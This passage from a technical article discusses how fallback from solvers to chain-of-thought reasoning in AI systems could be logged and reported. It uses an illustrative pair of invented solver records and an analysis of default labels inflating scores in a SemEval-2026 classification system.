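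Even a complete technical log may not be enough. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that records of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors miss many failures in high-risk work that people and AI systems do together. Such failures can arise because nobody was clear about who had to check what. A fallback log should therefore also show whether the person who relied on an answer saw its label, and what they did next.

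### A sample record

The AWS integration guide recommends logging the time, a request number, the question and answer, the formulas, the action taken, every rewrite, and the version of the rules. It also advises storing these logs where any tampering would be evident.

Short records can easily omit important information, as the guide's sample entry shows. The entry records the question "Am I eligible for parental leave?" and the premises that the employee works full-time and has 24 months of service. Neither premise appears in the question or the answer, so an auditor could not tell whether the employee supplied them or a model invented them. The entry also has no field for untranslated text.

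The two records below are a proposal, and the runs they describe are invented. Both runs begin with the contradictory formulas that code-davinci-002 generated for the dog problem. One system falls back immediately, and the other prompts the model to repair them.

| Field | System that falls back | System that repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Route | Chain-of-thought | Solver |
| Trigger | Contradiction (UNSAT) | Contradiction (UNSAT) |
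| Repair attempts | 0 | 1 |
| First formulas | `L = 30`, `L = t + h`, `t = L/2`, `h = L/6` | `L = 30`, `L = t + h`, `t = L/2`, `h = L/6` |
| Repaired formulas | None | `L = 30`, `L = b + t + h`, `t = L/2`, `h = L/6` |
| Solver and version | Z3 4.13.0 | Z3 4.13.0 |
| Last solver output | UNSAT | `t = 15`, no other solution |
| Final answer | 9 inches | 15 inches |
| Guarantee | None; the model's written reasoning is attached | 15 follows from the repaired formulas; no check that they match the problem |

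The fallback answer is right and the solver's is wrong, but an auditor who saw only the two-way labels would probably trust the solver's. If the formulas are recorded, the auditor can find the mistake without rerunning anything by comparing `t = L/2` with the problem, where the tail is half as long as the body.

The repair history is useful too. Without the first formulas, the second record would look like an ordinary success on the first attempt.

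A full record would also contain the original problem, the name and version of the language model, and all prompts and outputs. The exact version matters because a provider may change or withdraw a model, and then nobody can repeat the fallback. The solver step is easier to repeat because it requires only the formulas and the same version of Z3.

### Reporting fallback in benchmark results

A research paper is usually the only record outsiders have of thousands of answers, so it should include similar information in summary form. It should state what triggers fallback and whether the system then reasons, guesses or returns a default. It should also report the fallback rate and the accuracy with and without fallback, so that readers can calculate the accuracy of fallback answers and compare it with guessing.

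Ni and colleagues come close to this with a main table that lists each system's fallback policy and separates the scores with and without fallback, but leaves out the fallback rates. Canoğlu and Qara plot execution rate, accuracy on the problems that ran, and final accuracy side by side.

Defaults need the same reporting even when no solver is involved. Tran Tan and Dinh Thien (2026), in *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, describe a system for a competition in which programs classify politicians' interview answers. There are nine labels, including "Explicit" for a direct answer, "Dodging" and "Deflection". Some of their models write their reasoning before a label, and a script extracts the label in these steps:

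1. Look for the label in the expected field of the output.
2. If that fails, look for text after the word "Label:".
3. If that fails, search the whole output for any valid label.
4. If none appears, record "Explicit", the most common label in the training data.

In one test, a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-32B with thinking mode off reached the last step on 117 of 308 answers, or 38%. The label recorded for those answers reflects a formatting failure and contains no judgement by the model.

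Some of the defaults were probably right by chance. "Explicit" is the correct label for 91 of the 308 answers (30%), so if the failures fell at random, about 35 of the 117 defaults would be right and the other 82 or so would be false reports of a direct answer. Tran Tan and Dinh Thien warn that the default may inflate both precision and recall for "Explicit". Compared with leaving the answers blank, the default can raise recall (the share of truly explicit answers that the system finds) but cannot lower it. It would raise precision (the share of "Explicit" labels that are correct) only if the model's own "Explicit" labels were right less than about 30% of the time.

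The competition scores systems by macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each label and then averages over the nine labels. The run with 38% defaults scored 0.073, barely better than the score of about 0.051 that a program would get by labelling every answer "Explicit".

Turning on thinking mode reduced the default rate to zero on a sample of 100 answers and raised the score to 0.236. Better formatting explains some of this gain, but the model may also have judged the answers better, and the two runs used different numbers of answers. Scoring only outputs that contained a label would help separate the effect of better formatting from that of better judgement.

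The same uncertainty affects other results in the paper. Tran Tan and Dinh Thien compare 32 combinations of model and prompt, but give default rates only for the Qwen3-32B test, because a full count would have required reprocessing all the raw outputs. They report that defaults were most frequent when the small Qwen3-4B model had to write its reasoning before its label. With no worked examples, the base version of that model scored 0.230 when it gave only a label and 0.090 when it reasoned first. Without the default rates, readers can't tell whether the reasoning made its judgements worse or only made its labels harder to extract. A counter in the extraction script would have recorded the rates during the original runs.
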